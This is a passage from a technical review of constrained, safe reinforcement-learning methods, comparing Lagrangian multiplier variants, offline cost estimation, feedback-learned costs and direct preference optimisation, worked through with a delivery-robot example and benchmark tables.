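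In their experiments, PID control damped the oscillations in the Doggo task and set a new state of the art on Safety Gym. Others have found less of an advantage. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Saute RL*, compared PID with an ordinary Lagrangian version of TRPO, an older relative of PPO, and saw no significant difference even after considerable tuning. On a task in which a simulated car drives to a goal, their results during training were:

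| Method | Mean cost | Cost exceeded in 10% of episodes | Cost exceeded in 1% of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO, no constraint | 19.9 | 52 | 68 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 16.7 | 51 | 64 |
| PID-Lagrangian | 13.7 | 48 | 83 |

PID had a lower mean cost than the ordinary multiplier but a higher worst-case cost. Neither Lagrangian method's cost was far below the unconstrained agent's. On another task, with a robot arm, none of the Lagrangian methods converged. Sootla and colleagues were promoting a rival method, so they had less reason to tune PID well, but they report the coefficients they used.

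Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, attribute the remaining oscillations to delay and to sensitivity to the coefficients. They use a more elaborate controller, active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), which estimates whatever is pushing the system off target and compensates for it. Both the ordinary multiplier and PID are special cases of their method. They report up to 74% fewer violations and up to 67% lower average cost, but these are the largest reductions they found, not typical ones.

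### Augmented Lagrangians

An augmented Lagrangian leaves the running total alone and adds a quadratic penalty to the policy's objective. For the delivery robot, the objective becomes

> 4 + 6p − λ(4p − 1) − (ρ/2)(4p − 1)²

After each round, the multiplier rises by ρ times the excess cost. Taking ρ = 0.2 makes this the same step as in the original cycle. The robot again drives fast at multipliers of 0 and 0.6. At 1.2, the quadratic term makes p = 0.625 its best choice, with a cost of 2.5. The excess of 1.5 raises the multiplier by 0.3 to exactly 1.5. At that price the best choice is p = 1/4, the excess is zero and nothing changes any more:

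> 0, 0.6, 1.2, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, …

The penalty alone would leave the robot slightly over budget, and the multiplier alone would give it no reason to prefer the mixture.

In practice, the quadratic term is harder to use than in this example. It depends on the average cost over all deliveries, so an algorithm can't simply compute it separately for each one. The usual solution is to measure the excess over the budget and weight the cost by λ plus ρ times that excess, which has the same form as PID's proportional term. Stooke and colleagues show that the quadratic penalty and the proportional term add the same kind of damping, but the quadratic penalty also brings in the curvature of the cost, which can reduce damping in some directions.

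Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, apply the idea to a stricter problem, where the agent must satisfy a constraint in every state instead of keeping a total within budget. They object that PID adds settings to tune, lacks theoretical guarantees and often does no better than the ordinary update.

When a problem needs a separate multiplier for each state, a neural network has to predict them, which makes the oscillations worse. Raising the multiplier near a hazard may also raise it in safe states nearby. When the policy moves elsewhere, training on the new states may erase multipliers that are still needed in the old ones.

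The method, ALaM, uses the quadratic penalty to respond to violations immediately. It also trains the multiplier network differently. The usual approach adjusts the network's weights by gradient ascent, but the same change in weights can move the predicted multiplier a lot in one state and hardly at all in another. ALaM instead calculates a target multiplier for each state, then trains the network to reproduce those targets by supervised learning. Zhang and colleagues prove that the multipliers converge under standard assumptions and report better safety and reward than earlier methods. Their results don't carry over directly to a single budget, which needs only one multiplier and no network to predict it.

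*How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) studies policies that generate an action by gradually removing noise from a random starting point. It describes a failure in methods that learn from stored experience, in which the agent repeatedly samples policies with both high reward and high risk as the multiplier oscillates. Its augmented Lagrangian biases sampling towards the safe region, and the resulting agent met the safety threshold on every task in the evaluation.

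### Regularising the policy or the multiplier

Entropy regularisation, the small reward for randomness, also adds friction. In the delivery example, an entropy bonus with weight α curves the reward, and close to p = 1/4 the robot's equation becomes

> p″ + (16α/3) p′ + 16η(p − 1/4) = 0

With η at 0.04, a weight of 0.3 is enough to stop the swings, and p settles at 1/4. This damping gives an intuition for why entropy regularisation helped Ding and colleagues prove in 2023 that the last policy converges.

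A designer can instead regularise the multiplier by making it shrink slightly at every step. Shrinking it at a rate κλ adds friction of strength κ to the robot's equation. But the multiplier has to stay at 1.5 to balance reward against cost, and only a permanent violation of the budget can offset the shrinkage. The robot therefore settles with an excess cost of 1.5κ/η, which is 0.15 when η is 0.04 and κ is 0.004. The designer can correct for this by training with a tighter budget, but the size of the correction depends on the optimal multiplier, which is unknown at the start.

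The entropy bonus is the better choice if keeping to the budget matters more than getting the highest possible reward, because it distorts the reward that the policy pursues, whereas the shrinking multiplier distorts the budget.

### Solving for the multiplier on a frozen batch

Structural Dual Adaptation (SDLA), proposed by Yu and colleagues, drops the running total. After each batch of experience, it holds the recorded trajectories fixed and solves for a new multiplier from scratch.

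The ordinary Lagrangian is useless for this purpose, because its exact solution for a fixed policy jumps between the two ends of the permitted range. An entropy bonus doesn't help, because it is constant while the policy is fixed. SDLA therefore minimises a curved function:

> τ log E[exp((R − λC)/τ)] + λ(d − c) + λ²/(2β)

R and C are the total reward and cost of a trajectory, c is the average cost of the batch, and τ and β are settings. The first term is a smoothed maximum of R − λC over the batch. It approximates how well a policy could do with the multiplier at λ by favouring the best recorded trajectories. The last term keeps the multiplier from becoming too large.

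This function has a single minimum. The algorithm finds it with 15 rounds of ternary search, which discards a third of the remaining interval each time, so there is no step size to tune. Unless the solution lies at one end of the permitted range, it satisfies

> c + m(λ) = d + λ/β

Here m(λ) is another average of the batch's costs, weighted toward trajectories with a high R − λC. If the trajectories with the most weight have high costs, the multiplier can become positive while the average cost is still within budget. By contrast, a multiplier kept as a running total rises from zero only after a violation.

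The drawback is a new setting, β, that affects the final cost. Suppose the delivery robot has a negligible entropy bonus, so it can settle only where the multiplier is 1.5. At that multiplier, fast and slow deliveries have the same R − λC, so m(λ) equals c, and the condition gives c = (1 + 1.5/β)/2. The robot is exactly on budget if β is 1.5, 25% over if β is 1, and 25% under if β is 3. Yu and colleagues prove that the right β always depends on the optimal multiplier, so a designer has to find it by experiment.

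Their proof of convergence covers entropy-regularised policies stored in a table. It requires the policy's sensitivity to the multiplier, times the multiplier's sensitivity to the policy, to be below 1. A small β helps meet this condition, but it also put the delivery robot over budget.

Yu and colleagues report that, with neural networks, their method earns competitive rewards and tracks the budget more closely. On HASARD, a benchmark based on a first-person video game, their agent earned more than the human baseline in six of 18 settings while staying within the cost limit. This is impressive, but the comparison with people doesn't measure how much the new multiplier contributed.

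### Methods without a running total

Several other methods keep the cost critic but drop the accumulated multiplier. The oldest well-known one is Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Joshua Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017. At each update, CPO approximates the reward and the cost as linear around the current policy. It then looks for the policy that most increases the approximate reward while keeping the approximate cost within budget and staying close to the current policy.

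If the delivery robot drives fast 20% of the time, its expected cost is 0.8 and it has 0.2 left in its budget. Each increase of 0.01 in p adds 0.04 to the cost, so CPO can raise p by 0.05, to 1/4. CPO stops there because it carries over nothing from earlier rounds that would push p higher.

CPO still computes a multiplier to solve each local problem, but it discards the value afterwards, so old violations can't accumulate. Its weakness is that the local problem is only an approximation. Lim and Yoo (2026) show in *LOCU* that, for a method of this kind, the true cost after an update can exceed the budget by up to Lδ, where δ limits the size of the update and L measures how sharply the cost curves. Errors in the estimated cost add to this excess. CPO also needs a time-consuming search for a step that meets its conditions.

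CRPO's alternating reward and cost steps are simpler. If each step changes the delivery robot's p by 0.02, p will stay within about 0.02 of 1/4. The policy still oscillates, but the step size limits how far it moves, and there is no accumulated multiplier to cause a delay.

P3O, or penalised PPO, penalises cost only when the estimated cost is over budget, and progressively raises the penalty weight while violations continue. The weight only has to exceed the optimal multiplier, not match it, so it never has to be lowered again, and the cycle of raising and lowering disappears.

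FOCOPS keeps a multiplier, although researchers often group it with these methods. Lim and Yoo explain that it first calculates an ideal next policy, in which each action's probability is its current probability times exp((Aʳ − λAᶜ)/T). Aʳ and Aᶜ are the reward and cost advantages, and T controls how far the policy can move. FOCOPS then trains the network to match that ideal policy. The multiplier λ works as it does in PPO-Lagrangian, so a success for FOCOPS isn't evidence against multipliers.

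### How the remedies compare on CRAX

Tomilin and colleagues provide the broadest recent test of these methods. They trained seven safe reinforcement-learning methods, plus ordinary PPO, on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty. Each run lasted 500 million steps, and most results are averages over ten random seeds. A final policy counted as safe if its cost per episode stayed below 25. The table converts their percentages into counts out of 24 settings. A win means the method earned the highest reward of all the safe methods.

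| Method | How it handles cost | Safe | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | Running total | 23 | 2 |
| FOCOPS | Multiplier, with a limit on policy change | 20 | 6 |
| PPO-PID | PID multiplier | 19 | 1 |
| P3O | Rising penalty on excess cost | 17 | 8 |
| CRPO | Alternating steps | 14 | 3 |
| PPO with cost subtracted from reward | Fixed penalty | 12 | 1 |
| PPO-Sauté | Remaining budget as an input to the policy | 6 | 1 |
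| PPO | None | 3 | 2 |

No method was best at both earning reward and staying within budget. Despite its theoretical problems, the ordinary multiplier was the most reliable at staying within budget. It met the limit in all 16 settings at the two harder levels but didn't have the highest reward in any of them. P3O had the highest reward most often but exceeded the budget in seven settings.

The final policies trained with PID control did worse on safety than those trained with the simple update it was meant to improve. The PID policies met the limit on all eight tasks at the first level, four at the second and seven at the third. These results don't test the main claim for PID, which is that it reduces violations during training.

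*GUARD* (2023), an earlier benchmark, found a similar pattern. Lagrangian methods were generally the safest, while CPO and its relatives earned rewards close to those of unconstrained agents but were less safe, especially with complex robots. On robot arms, the Lagrangian methods struggled to earn any reward.

The running total may explain both the safety and the low rewards. Early in training, an agent that ignores cost might incur 200 per episode against a budget of 25. Each round at that cost adds 175 to the total, while a round with no cost subtracts only 25. It would then take seven rounds with no cost to offset one of these, and the multiplier could stay too high for much of the run. Neither benchmark tests this explanation directly.

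The results for PPO-Sauté are a reason to be cautious about tests that inventors run on their own methods. In the car task above, Sootla and colleagues reported a mean cost of 0.2 for their method, against 16.7 for TRPO-Lagrangian. On CRAX, the PPO version was safe in only a quarter of the settings.

The counts of wins deserve less weight than the counts of safe settings. Tomilin and colleagues varied the settings of each method and found that the cost of PPO-Lagrangian, PPO-PID and FOCOPS stayed close to the limit across most of them. Reward depended much more on ordinary PPO settings unrelated to safety. On a task in which a robot pushes a block, lowering PPO's limit on policy change from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the rewards of PPO-Lagrangian, PPO-PID and P3O from between 25 and 34 to about 81, which put all three ahead of FOCOPS. Some of the differences in reward may therefore come more from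 tuning than from how a method handles cost.

### Several constraints at once

CRAX gives each agent a single budget. When there are several budgets, their multipliers can interfere. Lim and Yoo trained a simulated ball to roll around a circle while staying inside a boundary and between a minimum and a maximum speed. If the ball is sometimes too fast and sometimes too slow, both speed multipliers rise. One pushes the ball to slow down and the other pushes it to speed up, so they partly cancel, and both violations can continue while the multipliers grow. Constraints that push in the same direction cause the opposite problem, because the policy is penalised twice for the same behaviour.

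They tested PID control on this task with 30 combinations of coefficients and five seeds for each. They also used gradient shaping, an existing technique that reduces such interference. The values of K_I ranged from 0.0001 to 1, each ten times the last, and the cost stayed relatively stable near the limits only in a narrow range around 0.001.

This seems to contradict the finding on CRAX that PPO-PID keeps its cost near the limit under most settings. Lim and Yoo suggest that the number of constraints explains the difference, which is plausible. But their evidence comes from one task, where they were testing a competitor to their own method. Each of their learning curves also averages all the runs that share one coefficient, so the average could hide a good combination of coefficients among bad ones.

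That method, LOCU, extends CPO to many constraints. At each update, it looks for the step that most increases reward while satisfying every constraint, according to a local approximation. Before solving this problem, it sets aside constraints that the update can't violate and expresses the remaining directions of change in perpendicular coordinates, so that two nearly identical constraints don't make the calculation unstable. If the policy is already over budget, LOCU looks for a step that reduces all the current violations without breaking the constraints the policy still meets.

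In a task where a two-legged robot had to reach goals under six constraints, LOCU satisfied all six by the end of training. It still satisfied all the constraints, and maintained its reward, after Lim and Yoo added 12 looser duplicates. An existing method that solves a similar problem without the perpendicular coordinates prioritized the wrong constraints, because violations of the height and tilt limits were about 30 times the permitted level and distorted the calculation.

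LOCU is not guaranteed to reach the best policy overall. It also depends on cost critics and on new experience after each update, which lets it correct wrong estimates.

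## What goes wrong when cost is estimated from fixed data

An online agent that underestimates a cost soon incurs it, which raises the multiplier. Offline training provides no such correction, so the cost critic must accurately estimate the cost of behaviour that may not appear in the data at all.

### How the critic's errors grow

The cost critic's target includes a prediction of future cost, which depends on the action the new policy would choose in the next state. If the dataset has no example of that action in that state, the critic estimates its cost from other examples, and there is no recorded outcome to check the estimate against.

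The guess then becomes part of the target for the previous state, and so on back to the start of the episode. This is bootstrapping, the use of predictions as targets. Suppose a policy's true discounted cost is 4 and γ is 0.99. If every target is too low by 0.008, the errors add up to 0.008/(1 − 0.99) = 0.8, and the critic predicts 3.2.

The critic can underestimate the cost of the actions a policy chooses even if its estimates are right on average. Suppose two actions missing from the data each cost 4, and the critic independently estimates each at 3 or 5 with equal probability. At least one estimate will be 3 in three cases out of four, so a policy that picks the action with the lower estimate will choose actions with an average estimated cost of 3.5 instead of 4. Training a policy to reduce estimated cost likewise steers it towards actions whose cost the critic has underestimated.

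Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LexiSafe*, derive a bound that shows what makes the problem worse. For a policy trained offline to minimise cost, they bound the excess over the budget by a quantity proportional to

> √K / ((1 − γ)² √N)

Here N is the number of recorded samples, and K is the largest ratio of how often the new policy visits a state-action pair to how often that pair appears in the data. If the new policy takes an action that is missing from the data, K is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. Long tasks also need much more data, because doubling the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), requires 16 times as much for the same guarantee. Yang and colleagues concede that K is hard to estimate in practice.

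### A multiplier stuck at zero

Suppose the delivery robot has a looser budget of 3.5 per delivery. Always driving fast costs 4, so the best policy drives fast on 87.5% of deliveries and earns 9.25. Now suppose the critic underestimates cost by 20% and predicts 3.2 for a fast delivery. With a step size of 0.1, the first update of the multiplier is

> λ = max(0, 0 + 0.1 × (3.2 − 3.5)) = 0

Every later update gives the same result. The robot always drives fast and its true cost is 14% over budget, but the training log shows a policy well within the limit. A robot learning online would have measured a cost of 4 and raised the multiplier by 0.05 per round, reaching the correct 1.5 after 30 rounds.

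With the original budget of 1, the same error is harder to spot because the multiplier does rise. It balances reward against estimated cost at 6/3.2 = 1.875, above the correct 1.5. But a policy whose estimated cost exactly meets the budget drives fast on 31% of deliveries, at a true cost of 1.25. So a large multiplier is not evidence that a policy is safe. If the critic instead overestimated cost by 20%, the robot would stay within budget and lose only 0.25 in reward.

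A designer who knew the size of the error could compensate by training with a tighter budget, here 2.8 instead of 3.5, but measuring the error requires running the policy.

The alternative is off-policy evaluation, which estimates a new policy's cost from data that other policies collected. Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025), in *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe these estimates as highly unstable. They point out that an early offline method with a multiplier (Le, Voloshin and Yue, 2019) needs four such evaluations per iteration, so errors can build up across iterations.

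### Staying close to the data

BCQ-Lagrangian and BEAR-Lagrangian try to keep the policy away from actions whose cost the critic can't estimate reliably from the data. BCQ trains a generative model to propose actions like the recorded ones and lets the policy adjust them only slightly. BEAR lets the policy choose its own actions but penalises it if they fall outside the range of the recorded ones. Both Lagrangian versions raise the multiplier when the cost critic's estimate is over budget.

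Both restrictions should make the critic more accurate, but the multiplier still depends on the critic, so it can get stuck at zero. Staying close to the data also doesn't make a policy safe if the data include reckless driving. BEAR-Lagrangian exceeded a strict budget on seven of eight tasks in tests by Chemingui and colleagues.

Constraints-penalised Q-learning (CPQ) treats actions outside the data as unsafe. It trains the cost critic to predict high costs for them, then ignores the reward of any action whose predicted cost is over the limit. As a result, the critic overestimates the cost of unfamiliar actions, whereas the usual error is to underestimate it. Yang and colleagues object that the penalty can distort the critic's other estimates. The cut-off can also reduce reward. With a budget of 1, CPQ would rule out fast deliveries altogether, and the robot would earn 4 instead of 5.5.

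COptiDICE avoids evaluating unrecorded actions by reweighting the recorded ones. Suppose half of the recorded deliveries were fast. Giving each fast delivery a weight of 0.5 and each slow one a weight of 1.5 produces the visit frequencies of the best policy, with an average cost of exactly 1. The new policy then imitates the weighted data. In a longer task, the weights also have to be consistent with how actions lead to later states, so COptiDICE estimates them with neural networks, using a multiplier to penalize cost. To leave room for error, it limits an upper estimate of cost. Even so, it had poor results in tests by Yang and colleagues, who blame inaccurate weights.

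The Constrained Decision Transformer learns to predict each recorded action from the preceding steps and from the reward and cost accumulated over the rest of the trajectory. It uses no critic and no bootstrapping. At run time, the user specifies a target reward and a target cost, which shrink as the agent receives reward and incurs cost.

The network has to guess what to do when the data contain nothing like the request. For example, a user could ask the delivery robot for a reward of 5.5 and a cost of 1, when every recorded delivery had a cost of either 0 or 4. *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* argues that giving the transformer the reward and cost targets in the same form also makes constraint satisfaction unreliable, because a reward target is something to aim for and a cost target is a limit. It proposes treating the cost target as a boundary.

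### O3SRL: choosing among a few multipliers

Chemingui and colleagues keep the multiplier but drop the separate evaluation of each policy. Their method, O3SRL, gives every recorded step a new reward,

> r′ = r − λ(c − (1 − γ)d)

where r and c are the recorded reward and cost, and the factor (1 − γ) spreads the budget d over the steps. Any ordinary offline algorithm can then train on the relabelled data.

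O3SRL chooses λ from a short list, which has five values between 0 and 5 in the main experiments. It uses EXP3, a standard algorithm for making repeated choices among options with uncertain outcomes. EXP3 draws a value, the policy takes ten gradient steps with it, and EXP3 then adjusts that value's probability according to the estimated total of r′. A lower total makes the value more likely to be drawn again, because the dual problem is to find the multiplier that minimizes the Lagrangian.

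The delivery robot example, with its budget of 1, shows why this works. If the robot always drives fast, its Lagrangian is 10 at λ = 0 and −5 at λ = 5, so EXP3 shifts towards 5. If it always drives slowly, the values are 4 and 9, and EXP3 shifts towards 0. Ten gradient steps hardly change a neural network, so the policy responds to something like the average of recent multipliers. If EXP3 draws 5 on 30% of the rounds and 0 on the rest, that average is 1.5. This may be why O3SRL stayed within budget and lost little reward with only two multiplier values.

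Chemingui and colleagues prove that the error of an idealised version of their method has three parts: the error of the offline algorithm, a part that shrinks with more rounds, and a part that shrinks with a longer list of multipliers. The proof applies to the average of all the policies, but they use the last policy in their experiments.

O3SRL removes the instability of repeated evaluations, but it still estimates the total of r′ from fixed data. With the same budget of 3.5 and 20% underestimate as before, the Lagrangian for a robot that always drives fast appears to be 11.5 at λ = 5 and 10 at λ = 0, so EXP3 favours λ = 0. The true value at λ = 5 is 7.5, which would have led EXP3 to favour λ = 5 instead.

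O3SRL still performed well in experiments. On eight BulletSafetyGym tasks with a budget of 5, half the strictest budget in the usual protocol, it was the only one of nine methods to keep its average cost within budget on every task. Among the safe methods, it had the highest reward on two tasks and the second highest on five. On seven SafetyGymnasium tasks with a budget of 10, it stayed within budget on six.

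However, the average cost can be within budget even when one run goes well over it. On the task where a drone flies down a corridor, O3SRL's normalised cost averaged 0.68 over three runs, with a standard deviation of 1.18. Costs can't be negative, so these figures imply that one run had a cost of about twice the budget and the other two had almost none.

The method's results also depend on the largest multiplier in the list. With a maximum of 2 instead of 5, O3SRL went over budget on five of the eight tasks, and on one of them its cost was 13 times the limit. With a maximum of 10, it stayed within budget on all eight but usually earned less reward than with 5. Chemingui and colleagues could see that 5 was a good choice because they tested the policies in a simulator, which a designer with only a dataset can't do.

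They also compared O3SRL with fixed multipliers on a task where a drone flies in a circle. With a budget of 5, the best safe fixed multiplier earned a normalised reward of 0.47, against 0.49 for O3SRL. With a budget of 40, the rewards were 0.52 and 0.65. So adapting the multiplier increased the reward mainly when the budget was loose. Under the strict budget, its main benefit was avoiding the need to run five policies to find a safe multiplier.

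### LexiSafe: learning only from recorded actions

LexiSafe builds on implicit Q-learning, an offline algorithm that avoids guessing the values of unrecorded actions during training. A second network learns a value for each state from the actions recorded there, and the critic's target uses this value instead of a prediction for the action the new policy would choose.

LexiSafe deliberately overestimates the cost value of each state. Its loss function weights underestimates by 0.7 and overestimates by 0.3. If half of the recorded deliveries cost 4 and half cost 0, the estimate is 2.8 instead of the true average of 2. This bias counteracts underestimation but makes the critic a poor guide to how much of the budget remains.

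Training has two phases. The policy first learns to imitate recorded actions with low cost, by weighting each one by exp(−βAᶜ), where Aᶜ is the cost advantage and β is a setting. It then learns to imitate actions with high reward, and a multiplier on the cost advantage helps prevent it from forgetting what it learned in the first phase. The name refers to lexicographic order, in which a lower priority is considered only after the higher one is settled. A version for several costs adds a phase for each.

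The multiplier is the weak part of this design. Yang and colleagues suggest updating it with the average cost of a random batch from the dataset, but those costs reflect the policies that collected the data, not the one being trained. If half of the recorded deliveries were fast, the batch would cost 2 on average, and with a budget of 1 the multiplier would keep rising even if the new policy always drove slowly. If only one in five was fast, the average would be 0.8, and the multiplier would stay at zero however the new policy drove. The version for several costs averages the cost critic's predictions instead, so it depends on the critic again.

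The theory has a similar gap. It bounds excess cost for the policy at the end of the first phase, and lost reward for the policy at the end of the second. Yang and colleagues assume that the second phase preserves safety, and rely on experiments to support this.

In those experiments, LexiSafe stayed within budget on all 12 tasks. So did two of the five methods they compared it with: FISOR, which aims for no violations at all, and LSPC-O, the method from the 2024 paper on latent safety-constrained policies. LexiSafe's advantage was in reward:

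| Method | Average reward, five SafetyGymnasium tasks | Average reward, seven BulletSafetyGym tasks |
|---|---|---|
| FISOR | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| LSPC-O | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| LexiSafe | 0.79 | 0.61 |

The comparison didn't include O3SRL. In a driving task with separate costs for crashes and speeding, Yang and colleagues also tried subtracting the costs from the reward with fixed weights. They raised the weight on crashes from 10 to 5,000, and none of the resulting policies was satisfactory. LexiSafe met both cost limits, whichever cost it prioritized.

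### Learning the cost from feedback

All of these methods need a dataset that records the cost of every step. If people have supplied only judgements, a designer who wants to keep the Lagrange multiplier has to fit a cost model first. Gong and colleagues argue that this can work for language models, where each decision is independent, but that errors in the learned rewards and costs accumulate over long control tasks.

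PbCRL, the method in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, starts from the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of comparisons. If the cost model gives two trajectories total costs of Ĉ₁ and Ĉ₂, the probability that a person judges the first one safer is

> P(first is safer) = 1 / (1 + exp(Ĉ₁ − Ĉ₂))

Preference comparisons depend only on the difference in cost between two trajectories, so PbCRL also collects safety labels. It treats each label as a comparison with an imaginary trajectory exactly at the limit, whose cost it sets to zero.

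A model can rank every trajectory correctly and still get the average cost wrong. Suppose the cost limit is 20, nine trajectories cost 10 each, and the tenth costs 200 because one collision led to several more. The average is 29. A cost model that assigned 50 to the tenth trajectory would still rank and label all ten correctly, but its average would be 14, so the multiplier would be updated as if the policy were within the limit. The paper argues that Bradley–Terry models tend to make this mistake because they produce roughly symmetric distributions, while real costs have a long upper tail.

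PbCRL corrects this with a dead zone, which requires unsafe trajectories to have an estimated cost above δ instead of just above zero. With δ = 1, the safety loss pushes up an unsafe trajectory's estimate of 1 with a force of 0.5, compared with 0.27 without the dead zone. The table gives the true costs of policies trained online with a multiplier and four sources of cost:

| Task (limit) | True cost | Bradley–Terry | PbCRL | RLSF |
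|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal (20) | 20.70 | 26.97 | 18.50 | 8.20 |
| Push (35) | 36.17 | 41.85 | 34.86 | 20.05 |
| Button (40) | 38.25 | 50.78 | 37.51 | 4.26 |

The standard model exceeded the cost limit on all three tasks, by 20% to 35%, while PbCRL stayed slightly under it. But PbCRL also needed new labels, collected during training, to update the cost model and adjust δ. When the cost model learned from offline data alone, the true cost exceeded the limit on both Goal (22.70) and Push (37.48). The dead zone makes up for most of the underestimation, and the new labels make up for the rest. PbCRL also assumes that the labels contain no mistakes.

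RLSF, from *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (2024), errs in the opposite direction. People label whole segments of a trajectory, and the method turns the problem into classification with noisy labels. A harmless step can be labeled unsafe because of the segment around it. The PbCRL paper suggests that overestimated costs explain why RLSF's policies were so cautious. On Button, the RLSF policy incurred about a tenth of the permitted cost and earned a negative reward.

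Working out which steps made a trajectory unsafe is a credit assignment problem. *TraCeS* estimates each step's effect on safety from labels for whole trajectories. *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues, 2026) starts from stop-feedback, in which a supervisor signals once, at the first unsafe moment, and spreads that signal over the steps of the trajectory. For example, a single cost of 1 at step 50 might become a cost of 0.1 on each of the ten steps leading up to it. The critic then has a signal close to the actions that caused the problem and doesn't have to pass it back through many uncertain predictions.

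Gelo and colleagues prove that redistributing cost within each trajectory without changing its total leaves the set of permitted policies and the optimal Lagrangian unchanged. In highway driving and robotic manipulation, they report substantially fewer violations than with the original signal or a classifier, and they say the method tolerates some wrong labels. But redistribution adds no information to the feedback. A supervisor who stops a drive at the first unsafe moment doesn't learn how much harm would have followed, so a budget on this cost limits how often the agent has to be stopped rather than how much damage it does.

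*OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) works with even less information. It assumes no recorded rewards or costs, only a large set of successful trajectories of mixed safety and a small set of unsafe ones. Its cost model learns to assign higher total cost to the unsafe trajectories than to the mixed ones. Some mixed trajectories are just as dangerous, so some of these comparisons are wrong, but they are right on average. A cost critic then learns from the model's output, and the policy imitates the mixed set while a penalty steers it away from actions with high predicted cost.

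This critic makes predictions for the new policy's own actions, so OSIL adds the usual offline error to the cost model's errors. Imitation limits their effect by keeping the policy close to the data. In six tasks, OSIL was about as safe as a Constrained Decision Transformer trained with the true rewards and costs. Burnwal and colleagues varied the number of unsafe examples on only one task, where OSIL's performance declined gradually as they cut it from 50 to 5.

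The penalty in OSIL doesn't depend on a budget. It grows when the critic predicts that the policy's first action will cost more than the recorded one, and shrinks when it predicts the opposite. If the critic predicts that the policy's action will cost 0.5 more in every starting state, the penalty is 1.65 times its base value, whether the designer can tolerate one collision per trip or none. OSIL can make a policy safer than the behaviour it imitates, but a designer can't use it to set a specific average cost, such as 1.

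## The case for learning the policy directly from labelled behaviour

If the goal is a policy, learning a cost function is only an intermediate step, and any error in the cost function carries over into the policy. Proponents of direct methods conclude that it's better to fit the policy directly to the labels.

In the PreSa paper, Gong and colleagues point to errors in learned rewards and costs, and to further errors that bootstrapping adds when a policy trains against them. In the TraC paper, Gong and colleagues attribute instability to the combined optimisation, which adjusts the policy to lower an objective and the multiplier to raise it. They add that many offline methods turn the budget into a limit at each time step, which discards information about the total cost of a trajectory.

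Verma and colleagues go further and call Lagrangian methods "not computationally feasible" because of nested optimisation. That claim is too strong, since PPO-Lagrangian never fully solves the inner problem. The argument about errors is better, but it shows only that a direct method has fewer things to learn. The policy network still has to generalise to states outside the data.

### From rewards to log ratios

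Direct methods rely on a piece of algebra that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, applied to language models. Their method, usually abbreviated DPO, starts from a standard objective. The policy should earn reward but pay a penalty, with weight α, for its Kullback–Leibler divergence from a reference policy. For a single decision, the objective is

> maximise E[r(a)] − α KL(π ‖ π_ref)

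and the exact solution is

> π*(a) = π_ref(a) exp(r(a)/α) / Z

The best policy multiplies each reference probability by an exponential of the reward. Z is the number that makes the results add up to 1. Computing Z means summing over every possible action, which is impractical when an action is a whole paragraph of text. But taking logarithms turns the solution into a formula for the reward:

> r(a) = α log(π*(a)/π_ref(a)) + α log Z

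Z is the same for every action, so it cancels when we subtract one action's reward from another's. The Bradley–Terry model uses only that difference.

Suppose the reference policy for the delivery robot drives fast half the time, and α is 6. Fast and slow deliveries earn 10 and 4, so the best policy drives fast 73% of the time. The log ratio is log(0.731/0.5) = 0.380 for fast driving and log(0.269/0.5) = −0.620 for slow driving. Multiplying these by α gives 2.28 and −3.72, which differ by 6, the original gap in reward. Anyone who knew the two policies and α could therefore work out the gap without seeing a reward.

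In a longer task, the total future reward Q*(s, a) replaces r(a), with the penalties for later departures from the reference already subtracted. The term α log Z becomes V*(s), the value of the state under the best policy. The difference between the two is the action's optimal advantage:

> A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s) = α log(π*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s))

Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, use this identity to learn from comparisons of trajectory segments. Their main version gives the policy a bonus for randomness, which amounts to using a reference policy that chooses every action equally often, and they note that it extends to other reference policies. TraC and PreSa use the version with a reference policy trained on the data. Adding up the advantages along a trajectory gives its score,

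> S(τ) = Σ γᵗ α log(π(aₜ|sₜ)/π_ref(aₜ|sₜ))

and the loss for a comparison in which τ⁺ beat τ⁻ is

> −log σ(S(τ⁺) − S(τ⁻)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

This loss depends only on the data, the reference policy and the policy being trained, so training becomes supervised learning, with no critic and no bootstrapping. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the same derivation and credits it with making training simpler and more stable. Rafailov and colleagues add that the policy still contains an implicit reward. A direct method therefore still estimates how good behaviour is, but the estimate and the policy are one object, so they are always consistent.

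### One loss value

Suppose someone watches a slow delivery and a fast one and judges the slow one safer. The reference policy again drives fast half the time, and α is now 1. Before training, the policy equals the reference, so both log ratios are zero and the loss is −log σ(0) = 0.693.

After some training, the robot drives slowly 75% of the time. The log ratio is log(0.75/0.5) = 0.405 for the slow delivery and log(0.25/0.5) = −0.693 for the fast one. The difference is 1.099, so the loss has fallen to −log σ(1.099) = −log 0.75 = 0.288.

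The strength of the next update is proportional to 1 − σ, which measures how wrong the policy still is and has fallen from 0.5 to 0.25. Rafailov and colleagues found that language models could degenerate without this weighting.

The loss would fall further if the robot drove fast even less often. If every comparison favours the slow delivery, training pushes the probability of driving fast towards zero. The loss doesn't include the budget, so the probability would settle at one quarter, the best value for a budget of 1, only if a quarter of the comparisons favoured the fast delivery.

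### What the derivation assumes

Scoring a trajectory by its advantages assumes people compare behaviour by its regret, meaning how much worse it is than the best available behaviour. Most earlier methods assumed people compare total reward. Hejna and colleagues give an example that favours regret. Suppose a robot earns a reward only when it reaches its goal, and two recorded segments end before it gets there. In one the robot moves towards the goal, and in the other it moves away. Both segments have a total reward of zero, but most people would prefer the first.

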